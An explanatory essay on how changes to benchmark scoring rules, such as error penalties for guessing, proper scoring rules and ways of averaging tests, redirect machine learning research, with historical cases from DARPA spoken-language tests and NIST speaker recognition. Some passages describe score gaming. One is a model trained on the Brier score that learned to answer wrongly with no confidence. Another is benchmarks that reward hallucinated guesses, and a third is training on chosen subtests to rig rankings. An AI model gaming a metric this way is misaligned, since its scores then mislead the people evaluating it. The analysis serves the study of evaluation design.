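# How changes to benchmark scoring rules have redirected machine learning research

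## What a scoring rule is and how a score steers research

In machine learning, programs learn a task from examples instead of following hand-written instructions. Researchers compare these systems mainly on benchmarks, which are shared tests consisting of a task, a set of test items and a rule for scoring systems on them. For example, someone with a new method for reading handwriting runs it on the same images of digits as everyone else and reports the percentage it reads correctly. If that percentage beats all earlier ones, the method is "state of the art", and this is often the paper's main claim. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) uses the computer scientist Moritz Hardt's phrase "iron rule" for the principle that a new method in machine learning gains acceptance largely by outscoring the old ones.

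Every benchmark score depends on choices about how to count, such as whether a wrong answer should be penalized more than no answer, or whether rare cases should weigh as much as common ones. Maintainers, the people or bodies that run benchmarks, make these choices and sometimes revise them. A revision may change only the ranking, or it may also change what researchers and companies work on next.

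### The parts of a benchmark

The task is what the system has to do, such as name a digit, transcribe a sentence or repair a program. The test items are the particular images, recordings or programs that represent the task. Maintainers hold these items out, meaning they keep them separate from the training examples, because a system that has trained on the answers can score well from memory.

The metric is the formula that scores the outputs. In 2021 Raji, Bender and colleagues, in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, described it as doing two jobs: it counts success and failure on each output, and it summarises those counts as a single number. The usual form, as Freiesleben and Zezulka set it out, is an average of errors:

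R(f) = (1/n) × Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f is the system, n is the number of test items, xᵢ is an item, yᵢ is its correct answer, and ℓ is the penalty for any difference between the system's output f(xᵢ) and yᵢ. For plain accuracy, ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and accuracy is one minus the average of ℓ over the test items. A maintainer can change ℓ, which alters the penalty for each kind of mistake, or change how the average is taken, which alters how much each item counts, for instance by giving rare items extra weight.

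Many benchmarks also average several tests into one aggregate score, and someone has to decide how many runs of each system to average. The number of runs matters because scores vary from run to run. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts by AI agents (programs in which a language model takes many steps on its own) at SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs. They found that a single-run score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked.

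The rest are test conditions, such as the wording of the instructions, the limits on time and memory, and the tools a system may use. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports the effect of one condition, the scaffold, which is the software that operates an agent and supplies it with tools. On SWE-bench Verified, switching scaffolds changed the score of OpenAI's GPT-5 by up to 11% and that of the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking by up to 15%.

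"Scoring rule" here means everything that turns a system's outputs into its published score, including the metric, the averaging and the test conditions, but not the task or the test items. Maintainers often change the scoring rule and the test items at the same time. The team behind Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on computer tasks, numbers its versions by how much work a change makes for everyone else. A correction to the program that checks the answers requires only regrading old outputs, while new tasks, new instructions or new limits on time and memory require running every system again. Version 4.0, from 2026, changed the scoring rule by giving all tasks a flat limit of eight hours, and changed the test items by dropping eight tasks.

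### Where shared testing came from

Shared scoring grew largely out of a funding problem. DARPA, the US defence research agency, had paid for years of artificial intelligence research whose proponents promised to solve translation or object recognition within a few years and never came close. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, budget cuts then left the agency's staff needing a way to judge whether a project had made progress. In the second half of the 1980s, they adopted the common task method. Raji and colleagues, following several linguists, credit it chiefly to Charles Wayne at DARPA and Fred Jelinek at IBM, and list three elements: public training data, competitors who all work on the same task, and a referee who scores their entries. For speech recognition, DARPA turned to the National Bureau of Standards, the federal measurement laboratory renamed NIST in 1988.

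A single percentage score depends on many small decisions, as the rules for the early tests show. *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests* (Pallett, 1987) set out how two contractors, Carnegie Mellon University and the engineering firm BBN, were to report results on sets of 100 recorded sentences. A sentence counted as correct only if the system got every word right and added none, so one error in an eight-word sentence made the whole sentence wrong. A separate word-level score counted only the one error. HONG-KONG counted as one word and BERING STRAIT as two. Contractors had to report results both with and without a grammar limiting which words could follow which. The sentence percentage was calculated over every sentence in the set, including any the system had rejected, so rejecting a sentence scored no better than getting it wrong.

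Pallett also barred contractors from tuning their systems to the test sentences. But to let contractors try different methods, the rules allowed so many exceptions that he conceded this use of the sentences amounted to training on the test.

Machine learning outside speech made the same change at about the same time. In 1987 David Aha, a graduate student at the University of California, Irvine, created a public repository of datasets there. Researchers had long split data into a training part and a test part, according to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), but now they all reused the same datasets as benchmarks. Speech researchers, who had been getting results twice a year, could now evaluate their experiments every hour, Raji and colleagues note. When scores arrive that often, researchers use them to decide what to try next as well as to report to the sponsor.

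### One set of answers, three winners

Suppose a test has 100 questions, 80 of a common kind and 20 of a rare kind, and three systems take it. Systems A and C answer every question. System B abstains on 30 questions, meaning it declines to answer them.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, common questions (of 80) | 64 | 54 | 52 |
| Right, rare questions (of 20) | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| Wrong | 30 | 8 | 34 |
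| Abstentions | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| **Score by accuracy** | **70** | 62 | 66 |
| **Score if each error costs a point** | 40 | **54** | 32 |
| **Score on the worse of the two groups** | 30% | 40% | **65%** |

System A has the highest accuracy. If each wrong answer loses a point, and so scores below an abstention, system B wins comfortably. If the published score is a system's result on the group of questions it handles worse, system C wins and A comes last.

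A small change in the scoring rule can change the ranking. If each error subtracts p points, A scores 70 − 30p and B scores 62 − 8p, so B overtakes A once p exceeds 8/22, a little over a third of a point. The ranking is just as sensitive to how the questions are weighted. Plain accuracy gives the rare questions 20% of the weight, because they make up 20 of the 100. If their weight rises to 28%, C overtakes A even with no penalty for errors.

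So far only the ranking has changed. Applying a different rule to existing outputs is re-scoring, which requires no new research. A rule starts to steer research when the developers of the losing systems decide what to do next. Under accuracy, B's developers have an easy way to take the lead: they can make the system guess at the 30 questions it skipped. If nine of those guesses were right, B would score 71 and pass A. With a one-point penalty for each wrong answer, the same nine right and 21 wrong guesses would lower B's score from 54 to 42, so its developers would do better to leave the abstentions alone or to work on telling good guesses from bad ones (how sure a system must be before guessing raises its expected score is a question for incentive theory). Under the worse-group rule, A's developers need eight more right answers among the 20 rare questions, and until they get them, improvement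 on the common 80 won't raise A's score.

### Four routes from a score to research effort

That argument assumes that developers care about the score. They might for at least four reasons, and a rule change could affect their research through any of them.

The most familiar way a score steers research is through publication. For *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past*, Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues (2023) interviewed 26 researchers in language processing. For these researchers, better benchmark results were the only kind of result that needed no further justification to reviewers. One said of the typical author that "their immediate goal has to be to get another 2%". Koch and Peterson, quoted in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), argue that when only top accuracy wins a prestigious publication, the safest choice is to make a small improvement to a proven method.

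In *Position: State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence*, Oh (2026) searched the abstracts of accepted papers at six large conferences for "state of the art" and its variants. In 2025, the share of abstracts using the term ranged from about 20% at ACL, a leading language-processing conference, to 41% at CVPR, a leading computer vision conference. Both shares had fallen since 2021, from 33% at ACL and 53% at CVPR. The figures indicate how often authors choose to make such claims in their abstracts, but they cannot show whether a top score gets a paper accepted, because Oh counted only accepted papers.

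Funding is an older route by which scores steer research. Senior researchers told Gururaja and colleagues that early DARPA grants were "patient money" with no required deliverables. One of them dated the change to Anthony Tether, who became the agency's director in 2001, and summed up the new attitude as "show me the metrics". Some interviewees blamed the focus on scores for the loss of support for ideas that did not perform well immediately, including neural networks. Others thought that shared metrics had united researchers and freed the field from techniques valued mainly for their elegance. These are recollections, some of them decades old, but none of the interviewees seems to have doubted that funding came to depend on metrics.

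Companies often have to choose which of several candidate versions of a model to release, a decision academics rarely face. If the launch announcement will lead with a headline score (the number by which systems are ranked and advertised), the candidate with the best score has an advantage that may have little to do with how well it serves customers. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany, describes chief executives reciting to shareholders their company's result on MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions. This is good evidence that executives care about the score, but it is harder for outsiders to establish whether the score decides which model is released.

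The last way a score steers research is through training. Developers can train a model to increase the metric, or something close to it, or they can add training data that resembles the test. A new scoring rule then changes the model directly, even if no one's view of what matters has changed. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems essay, the weaker of two models may score higher because it "crammed better for the test". The proposed remedy is to train every model on the same task-specific data before comparing them, which would itself change the test conditions.

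### What would show that a rule change redirected research

A research summary from the same institute, *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, comes close to saying that scores alone direct the field when it calls the benchmark "the only mechanism" that moderates what the community does. Interviews by Gururaja and colleagues suggest there are other influences. Interviewees said they also chose methods because ready-made software made them easy to try, and some thought that reviewers favoured approaches the reviewers themselves had invested in. Either of these could produce a shift that looks like the effect of a scoring rule.

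A causal claim therefore needs three things: a dated change in the rule, a later shift in methods or results that is larger than the normal variation between runs, and a comparison that rules out other causes. Ideally, the comparison is with a similar benchmark that kept its old rule over the same years, while researchers had access to the same methods, chips and money.

There is usually no comparison that isolates a scoring rule's effect on research. For example, support vector machines, Bayesian networks and several other methods declined after deep learning took off around 2014. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* reports that Koch and Peterson attribute part of this decline to benchmarks that suited deep learning, where more data and computing power reliably raise scores. They may well be right, but no rule changed on a particular day, and faster graphics chips and better software also favored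 deep learning.

Progress in research can also cause scoring rules to change. The Terminal-Bench team, for example, removed two tasks because all the latest models solved them on every attempt. Maintainers often act because a benchmark is saturated, meaning the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. Researchers may already be moving on by then, in which case a before-and-after comparison would overstate the new rule's effect.

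No one kind of evidence meets all of these demands. Incentive theory can identify exactly which behaviour a rule rewards, but it assumes developers who pursue the score and little else. Records of past changes, including those in speech tests, the translation metric BLEU and the move away from top-5 error in image recognition, provide dates and often results, but maintainers seldom kept the old version running for comparison. Counts of papers can reveal a shift across a whole field, but they depend on what researchers chose to write and what reviewers accepted. Interviews and histories give more insight into motives, but they rely on small samples and memories of distant events. Experiments that hold the systems fixed and vary only the rule give the cleanest comparison, but they show only who would win under another rule, not how the losers would respond. Live leaderboards, where companies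 compete in public and can respond within weeks, come closest to showing that response as it happens, but the companies rarely disclose which models they held back or why.

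## What incentive theory predicts when a scoring rule changes

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) provides economists' standard model of how workers respond when an employer can measure only part of their job. The paper discusses a proposal to pay teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to neglect curiosity and creative thinking in order to drill the basic skills on the test. The model gives conditions under which the critics are right, and it applies to machine learning if we replace the teacher with a research group and the pay with a benchmark score.

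### When only some of the work counts

Suppose a group divides its effort between accuracy (amount x), which the benchmark scores, and speed (amount y), which it ignores. Each unit of accuracy effort earns the group a. Each unit of speed effort earns b, because users care about speed even if the benchmark doesn't. Let the cost of effort be ½(x² + y²) + kxy, where k is positive if the two kinds of work compete for the same people and chips. The group does best when

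x = (a − kb)/(1 − k²) and y = (b − ka)/(1 − k²),

as long as neither amount is negative. With k = 0.5 and a = b = 1, the group puts 0.67 into each. If a rises to 1.5, accuracy effort doubles to 1.33 and speed effort halves to 0.33, although the reward for speed is the same as before. At a = 2 the group stops working on speed altogether.

If k is negative, the prediction reverses, because work on one task makes the other easier, as when cleaner training data improves both a model's accuracy and its uncertainty estimates. With k = −0.5, the same rise in a increases both kinds of effort. Holmstrom and Milgrom likewise argue that if teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach higher-order thinking, the case for rewarding teachers for test scores gets stronger.

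Their best-known result is that a fixed wage can be the best contract when the unmeasured task is essential and the worker will do some of it without extra pay. Maintainers can't similarly remove the reward for a high rank, because reviewers, customers and investors decide what it is worth. But maintainers can add speed to the score, which raises b.

There is some evidence that contestants divide their effort in roughly this way. In *Performance Manipulation*, Qiu, Yu and Xu (2026) used a language model to count the techniques in nearly 1,500 programs from Kaggle, a site that hosts machine learning contests. Stronger contestants used considerably more creative techniques than weaker ones, but about the same number of mechanical ones, such as trying many settings by brute force. This compares different contestants, so it doesn't show whether anyone shifts their effort after a rule change.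 Based on their theory, Qiu, Yu and Xu also recommend more top-heavy prizes, whereas Holmstrom and Milgrom would often weaken the bonus. The recommendations rest on different assumptions. In the Kaggle model, creative work raises the score, while in the teacher example the neglected work doesn't affect it.

When several developers compete, the same rule change can affect each of them differently. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) presents a model in which developers try to beat one another across several skills. The gain from improving at a skill is the skill's weight in the score multiplied by how much the improvement raises the chance of beating rivals. Under the usual formula for win probabilities, that chance changes most when two models are nearly level. Giving coding more weight should therefore matter most to developers in a close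 race on coding, and much less to one that is far ahead or far behind. In one example, two skills have equal weights, and each of two developers is four times as productive at a different one. Although both face the same rule, each invests only in its own strength.

### What Goodhart's law adds

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once policymakers use it for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

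Under Goodhart's law, a score can lose its meaning when people compete on it. This differs from the neglect in the example above, where the score still measured accuracy correctly but speed suffered. Before developers compete on a reading test, high scores may be a good sign of general reading ability. Once they do, some will find ways to raise their scores without improving that ability, and the scores become a less reliable sign of it. A new scoring rule may make the scores more reliable for a while, but it also gives developers a new target. Goodhart's law doesn't predict how long the improvement will last.

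### How sure a system must be before it guesses

Error penalties lead to a more exact prediction. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. A system with probability p of being right expects p − (1 − p)L points from answering. This is more than zero, the score for abstaining, only when

p > L/(1 + L).

| Points lost for an error (L) | Answer only if the chance of being right is above |
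|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

C. K. Chow derived the general rule in 1970 for pattern-recognition machines that can reject an unclear input instead of classifying it. When a wrong answer loses no points (L = 0), answering earns p points on average and abstaining earns none. Even a wild guess has some chance of being right, so abstaining never scores higher than guessing.

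In the earlier example, system B's guesses had a 30% chance of being right, so guessing raises its expected score only if the penalty for an error is less than 3/7 of a point.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) and *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) apply this reasoning to current benchmarks. The 2025 paper examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". It argues that adding a separate test for hallucinations won't help much while the main ones still reward guessing. A rough calculation supports this. Suppose a developer sets one guessing policy for ten equally weighted tests with equally many doubtful questions, and only one test deducts a point for a wrong answer. The average penalty for a wrong answer is then a tenth of a point,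 so the model should guess whenever it is more than about 9% sure.

The paper proposes adding penalties to the established benchmarks and stating the threshold in each question's instructions. If the threshold is t, the matching penalty is t/(1 − t). A model that can judge its chance of being right could then do well at every threshold. If the penalty is unstated, developers have to choose how cautious to make the model, and the right choice for one benchmark will be wrong for another.

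Some developers already train with penalties of this kind. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) explains that a fixed penalty used as a training reward teaches the model only one threshold. One earlier method, Reinforced Hesitation, trained a separate model for each penalty. If a maintainer raised the penalty from 1 to 3, a model trained with the old penalty would keep answering questions on which it was only 60% sure, and its developer would have to retrain it or filter its answers.

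### Rewarding honest probabilities

An error penalty only shows whether a system's confidence is above the threshold. A maintainer who wants to measure the confidence itself can ask for a probability and grade it with a proper scoring rule, which gives a system its best expected score when it reports its actual confidence.

The best-known example is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. If a system says its answer has probability q of being right, its penalty is (1 − q)² when the answer is right and q² when it is wrong. If the true probability is p, the expected penalty works out to

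(q − p)² + p(1 − p).

Only the first term depends on what the system reports, and it is zero when q = p. If a system has a 70% chance of being right and reports 70%, its expected penalty is 0.21. Reporting 100% raises the penalty to 0.30, and reporting 50% raises it to 0.25. Without squaring, the penalty would be the distance between q and the outcome, and the best report for the same system would be 100%.

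However, the second term causes trouble if developers train on the Brier score alone, because it is zero both when a system is bound to be right and when it is bound to be wrong. A model can therefore get an excellent Brier score by giving wrong answers and reporting no confidence in them. In an experiment from *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), training on the plain Brier score reduced a model's Brier penalty from 0.40 to 0.003, while its accuracy fell from 9% to zero.

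One fix is to give credit for right answers as well. If the score is accuracy minus the Brier penalty, a system that honestly reports its probability p of being right has an expected score of p², which rises with p. Reporting confidence honestly still maximizes the expected score, and giving bad answers on purpose no longer improves it.

### Combining tests is like counting votes

Averaging several tests into one score raises a different problem. *Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) proposed replacing the usual mean with methods from voting theory, treating the tests as voters and the models as candidates.

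Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, apply Arrow's impossibility theorem to benchmarks that combine rankings from several tests. No method of combining rankings can at once handle every possible set of rankings, keep any order that all the tests agree on, prevent one test from deciding the whole result, and rank any two models without regard to the others.

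They give an example in which the last condition fails. Four tests rank three models in the order X, Y, Z; three rank them Y, Z, X; and two rank them Z, X, Y. A model gets one win each time it beats another on a test, so X and Y tie with ten wins each. A fourth model then enters, which loses to Y on all nine tests and beats X on three. Y gains nine wins and X gains six, so Y takes the lead, even though the order of X and Y has not changed on any test.

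The plain mean doesn't have this weakness, but it depends on how widely scores vary on each test. Suppose X leads Y by ten points on one test and trails by eight on another. If the maintainer replaced half of the first test's answer key with random labels, X's lead on that test would shrink to about five points, and Y would have the higher mean.

Zhang and Hardt measured how far such irrelevant changes could move the rankings on 18 existing benchmarks. The more a benchmark's tests differed in how they ranked models, the less stable its overall ranking was. This finding is empirical and doesn't follow from Arrow's theorem, which also assumes that any combination of rankings could occur. The rankings from real tests are often more orderly than that, and *Beyond Arrow* (2026) examines when this allows a benchmark to meet the other conditions.

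The choice of average also affects where extra training helps. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, calculated how many of a benchmark's component tests a developer would have to train on to put a given model in first place. They did this for 22 models on MMLU's 57 subjects and for 4,507 models on the 24 tasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning problems. The table gives the median across models.

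| How the benchmark combines its tests | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Median score | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Majority of tests against each rival | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
| Mean win rate (average share of rivals matched or beaten) | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

When a benchmark ranks models by mean score across subjects, a gain from 30% to 100% on one weak subject counts in full, so a developer can concentrate on a few subjects with a lot of room for improvement. Under mean win rate, the same gain counts only to the extent that it moves the model past rivals on that subject. Switching from the mean to win rates should therefore push developers to spread their efforts, but it also makes the ranking depend on which other models enter.

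Gordienko and colleagues also proved that finding the smallest set of tests to train on is NP-hard under mean win rate, so no known method solves every case quickly. This offers little protection in practice, because ordinary optimization software found the exact answers for both benchmarks. Their calculation assumes that training on a test brings a perfect score and does no harm elsewhere, which makes cheating look easier. But the medians describe a typical model, and one already near the top may need to train on far fewer tests. Under the mean, 14% of the MMLU models could reach first place by training on five subjects or fewer.

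When a maintainer adds a separate ranking for some class of models, developers can compete for another first place. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) points out that a developer may then enter a model with no chance of winning overall, for instance because it could rank first among open-weight models.

### Why rankings can survive competition

In his essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt argues that benchmarks worked, even though the theory so far suggests that competition should have ruined most of them. He accepts nearly all the usual criticisms, including Goodhart's law, but argues that researchers mainly needed to know which model was better, and that rankings held up much better than the scores themselves.

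In image recognition, models' accuracy often changed when researchers moved them to a new dataset, even a similar one, but their ranking mostly stayed the same. Rankings on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, largely agreed with those on ImageNet, a much larger collection. Researchers also built a dataset called ImageNot from noisy web data, designed to be as unlike ImageNet as possible except in size. When they trained the main ImageNet-era models on it from scratch, the ranking was the same.

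If rankings are this robust, some rule changes should have little effect on research, because the same methods would win under the new rule. But these comparisons changed the images, not the metric. A rule that rewards something new, such as abstaining, could still reorder the models.

Hardt himself doubts that the argument covers language models. ImageNet's competitors trained on the same data, but language model developers choose their own and can prepare for a particular test. In *Leaderboard Incentives*, Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026) treat this as a game in which each developer's model has a true quality and the developer can pay for extra training aimed at the test. If overtaking the next model up costs less than the higher rank is worth, the game has no stable outcome, because at least one developer always has a reason to change how much it trains. In any stable outcome, no developer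 does extra training and the ranking reflects true quality.

Their remedy is the shared task-specific training from Hardt's essay. Once every model has had it, further training brings smaller gains, so a model needs more of it to overtake a rival. They tested this on Winogrande, a test of what pronouns refer to, with five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model. Without the shared training, 18 extra training steps were enough to change the ranking. After 3,000 shared steps, it would take an estimated 384,668. That figure is extrapolated from fitted curves, and the experiment defined larger models as better, but the difference is so large that shared training probably does make the ranking harder to change. If so, a maintainer can greatly alter developers' incentives without changing the metric.

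### The size and speed of the response

These models predict the direction of a change much better than its size. In the accuracy and speed example, the size depends on a, b and k. Outsiders can rarely measure any of these for a real laboratory, and even the sign of k is often unclear. The value of a also depends on whether anyone cares about the new score. If reviewers and customers keep quoting the old score, developers would have no reason to respond even if a maintainer set L at 9.

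Most of the predictions compare behaviour before a change with behaviour after everyone has adjusted, and give no timetable for the adjustment. The guessing rule suggests the timing could vary widely. If a model already estimates its chances of being right well, its developer can respond to a new penalty by changing the threshold for answering, perhaps within days. If the model's confidence has little to do with whether it is right, no threshold will help much, and the developer first has to find a way to improve the estimates, which could take years.

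## Speech and face recognition tests that put a price on particular errors

Tests of spoken dialogue systems on the Air Travel Information System (ATIS) task included an error penalty in 1991 and 1992 but not in 1993. People asked about flights and fares, and a system looked up the answers in a database. DARPA sponsored the work and NIST did the scoring. Systems received the queries as either written transcripts or recorded speech, and for each one they could return an answer or abstain by responding "No Answer".

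### A wrong answer counts double

The first ATIS tests took place in June 1990. That November, a committee of the DARPA programme suggested counting a wrong answer as twice as bad as no answer. According to Pallett (1991), in *Session 2*, it did so on "intuitive grounds". The resulting metric was

weighted error = 2 × (% wrong) + (% abstentions).

Subtracting this from 100 gives the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. The rule therefore amounted to a one-point penalty for each error, like those now proposed for language models, and it favoured answering whenever a system was more than 50% sure.

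The first weighted results, from February 1991, included two versions of the same Carnegie Mellon system in the text test. One had an extra module called SOUL that could correct or reject the main program's output. Both versions got 117 of 145 queries right. The plain version gave 24 wrong answers and abstained four times, while the version with SOUL gave 17 and abstained 11 times. SOUL lowered the weighted error from 35.9% to 31.0%, which tied for the best result in the test. If wrong answers and abstentions had counted the same, the two versions would have had identical scores.

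Teams may also have been adapting to other parts of the scoring rule. An answer needed only to contain the required information, and participants at the February 1991 meeting worried that some sites were padding their answers. *DARPA February 1992 ATIS Benchmark Test Results* (Pallett, Dahlgren and colleagues, 1992) describes the remedy, a maximum as well as a minimum for what a correct answer could include.

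SRI International, a research institute in California, tuned its system to the penalty. Appelt and Jackson (1992) explain in *SRI International Results February 1992 ATIS Benchmark Test* that the program scored its own reading of each query, mainly by the share of words it could account for, and abstained if the score was too low. The team set the cutoff at 0.85 for the official test, but typically used 0.5 when collecting data from live users.

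They also had to decide what to do after a query the system couldn't handle, because the next one might depend on it ("and which of those serve breakfast?"). In the official test, SRI's system responded to such a failure by refusing every later query until one clearly started a new topic. Appelt and Jackson called this a "ridiculous" way to treat a real user, but early trials had led them to think it was the best strategy for the evaluation.

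After the test, they ran the same system with six other settings. The table shows the official entry and three of the alternatives on the 687 text queries. The last column shows the same outputs re-scored with wrong answers and abstentions counted equally, as NIST did from 1993.

| Setting | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Weighted error | Unweighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep answering after a failed query | 554 | 72 | 61 | **29.8%** | 19.4% |
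| Official entry | 533 | 60 | 94 | 31.1% | 22.4% |
| Answer whenever possible | 565 | 98 | 24 | 32.0% | **17.8%** |
| Answer only when certain | 480 | 38 | 169 | 35.7% | 30.1% |

The "ridiculous" strategy was a mistake even under the rule it was meant for. Dropping it added 21 right answers and 12 wrong ones, so about 64% of the extra answers were right, above the 50% needed. Also removing the cutoff added 11 right answers and 26 wrong ones. Because only 30% of these were right, the weighted error rose, while the unweighted error fell. Answering whenever possible ranked sixth of the seven settings under the weighted rule but would have ranked first under the unweighted one.

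Appelt and Jackson had expected the settings to affect the weighted error more than they did. They welcomed the small effect because they thought a metric for comparing systems should depend on how much a system understands and only a little on its answering policy. But they warned that the weighted error could hide large differences in behaviour. In the speech test, the settings that produced the most and fewest answers were less than one point apart, although the system answered 68 more queries under one than under the other.

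### What happened when the penalty went

The weighting lasted through the November 1992 test. According to *1993 Benchmark Tests for the ARPA Spoken Language Program* (Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues, 1994), the programme manager at ARPA, as DARPA was then called, reconsidered it in 1993. In the December 1993 test, an abstention counted the same as a wrong answer. The paper gives no reason for the change.

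Some arguments against the weighting could have played a part. SRI's researchers believed that live users would lose interest if a system kept saying it didn't understand, so they thought a doubtful answer was often better than none. The metric could also give odd results. *Benchmark Tests for the DARPA Spoken Language Program* (Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues, 1993) lists a text entry from the Canadian institute INRS with 317 right answers, 327 wrong ones and 30 abstentions, for a weighted error of 101.5%. In the speech test, INRS's unfinished recogniser in effect rejected every recording, so its system abstained on all 674 queries. Its weighted error was 100%, slightly better than the text entry's.

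Incentive theory predicts that systems would always answer once abstaining had no advantage over guessing. The next table gives the share of queries on which each team's best official entry abstained, calculated from the counts in the two NIST reports. CRIM is a research centre in Montreal, and the Unisys group had entered as Paramax in 1992.

| Team | Text, Nov. 1992 (weighted) | Text, Dec. 1993 (unweighted) | Speech, Nov. 1992 (weighted) | Speech, Dec. 1993 (unweighted) |
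|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T | 4.7% | 0% | 8.6% | 0% |
| BBN | 8.0% | 0.1% | 7.4% | 0.1% |
| Carnegie Mellon | 0.7% | 0% | 1.0% | 0% |
| MIT | 3.6% | 0% | 8.6% | 0% |
| CRIM | 2.8% | 1.0% | 6.7% | 1.2% |
| SRI | 7.0% | 8.0% | 9.8% | 10.1% |
| Unisys | 29.2% | 22.3% | no entry | 22.5% |

Four of the seven teams almost completely stopped abstaining, and CRIM came close. NIST's staff wrote at the time that most developers appeared to have changed their strategies because of the new policy. SRI and Unisys kept abstaining although they gained nothing by it. A software fault probably explains part of SRI's abstaining, because a corrected version that arrived too late for the official results abstained on only 15 text queries instead of 62.

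Other things changed along with the rule. The 1993 test used new queries and a larger database covering 46 cities, and the systems had had another year of development. Abstentions were also falling before the penalty ended. Across all text entries, they made up about 19% of responses in February 1991, 13% in February 1992 and 11% in November 1992, although the 1991 figure covers only the queries that made sense on their own. Better systems have less need to abstain, so some further decline was likely even without the rule change.

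But improvement alone can't explain what the first four teams did. In November 1992 their best text entries failed to answer correctly 378 times, and 115 of those failures (30%) were abstentions. In December 1993 they failed 362 times, with 361 wrong answers and one abstention. This is good evidence that the rule change altered the teams' behaviour, even without a comparison group that kept the old rule.

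There is much less evidence that the penalty altered their research. A developer could make this change by lowering a cutoff, as SRI's experiments had shown. The penalty also had little effect on who won. Re-scoring the 11 text entries of November 1992 without it does not change their ranking. In February 1992 SRI would have dropped from second to fourth, but Carnegie Mellon would still have come first, with a system that abstained on only three of 687 queries. If a team could do that well by understanding more queries, the penalty gave it little reason to work on recognising the ones it didn't understand.

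### The cost of accepting an impostor

Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, observe that developers can trade one type of error for another "in uninteresting ways", and that a new method should ideally beat the old ones at every trade-off. But a benchmark maintainer who wants a single headline score has to choose one trade-off. NIST expresses that choice as a formula in its speaker recognition evaluations, which began in 1996.

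In these evaluations a system compares a recording with earlier speech from a known person and decides whether the voice is the same. It can make two kinds of error. A miss is a failure to accept the right speaker, and a false alarm is the acceptance of someone else. NIST's detection cost combines the two rates:

cost = C_miss × P_miss × P_target + C_fa × P_fa × (1 − P_target).

P_miss and P_fa are the error rates, C_miss and C_fa are the costs assigned to each type of error, and P_target is how often the right speaker is assumed to turn up in practice. NIST chooses P_target, which needn't match the share of true matches in the test. NIST then divides the result by the cost of the best policy that ignores the recordings. With the settings discussed here, that policy is to reject everyone, so any system with a normalised cost above 1 does worse than that policy.

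Up to 2008, NIST set the cost of a miss at 10, the cost of a false alarm at 1 and the target probability at 0.01. For the main test of 2010 it changed the cost of a miss to 1 and the target probability to 0.001. After normalisation, the two rules are easy to compare:

old cost = P_miss + 9.9 × P_fa

new cost = P_miss + 999 × P_fa

The new settings increased the weight of a false alarm relative to a miss about 100-fold. They suit searches for one person across a huge number of calls, where even a low rate of false alarms would produce far more false matches than real ones.

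Suppose a system misses 5% of true matches and accepts 1% of impostors. Under the old rule its cost is 0.05 + 0.099, or about 0.15, far below the cost of rejecting everyone, which is 1 under both rules. The new rule raises the system's cost to 0.05 + 9.99, or about 10. To get back to 0.15 with the same miss rate, it would have to accept only about one impostor in 10,000.

As in ATIS, developers could respond by moving a threshold. If a stricter threshold gave the same system 20% misses and 0.02% false alarms, its old cost would rise to 0.20, but its new cost would fall from 10 to 0.40. Finding the right threshold in advance was difficult. NIST scored the accept and reject decisions each system actually made, so two systems that were equally good at telling voices apart could get very different official scores. It also calculated the lowest cost each system could have reached if its developers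 had picked the threshold after seeing the answers. The gap between the two costs measured how badly they had set the threshold.

To make the best decisions, a system needs scores with a definite meaning. A well-calibrated system can report a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the recordings are if the speakers are the same than if they are different. The system should accept a match when this ratio is above 9.9 under the old rule and above 999 under the new one. Developers can check the higher threshold only by studying impostors who sound almost exactly like the target, and those are rare. With a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000, a practice set of 10,000 impostor comparisons produces about one false alarm, which is too few to set a threshold.

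Niko Brümmer and Edward de Villiers described the consequences in a 2013 paper, *The BOSARIS Toolkit: Theory, Algorithms and Code for Surviving the New DCF* (DCF stands for detection cost function). Teams at first didn't know how to calibrate their systems for the new rule, and NIST had underestimated how many comparisons its test would need. Both found that they needed much larger sets of comparisons. Brümmer, de Villiers and others then built free software to calibrate and evaluate systems on sets of that size. Researchers had to change what they worked on more than most ATIS teams did when their rule changed.

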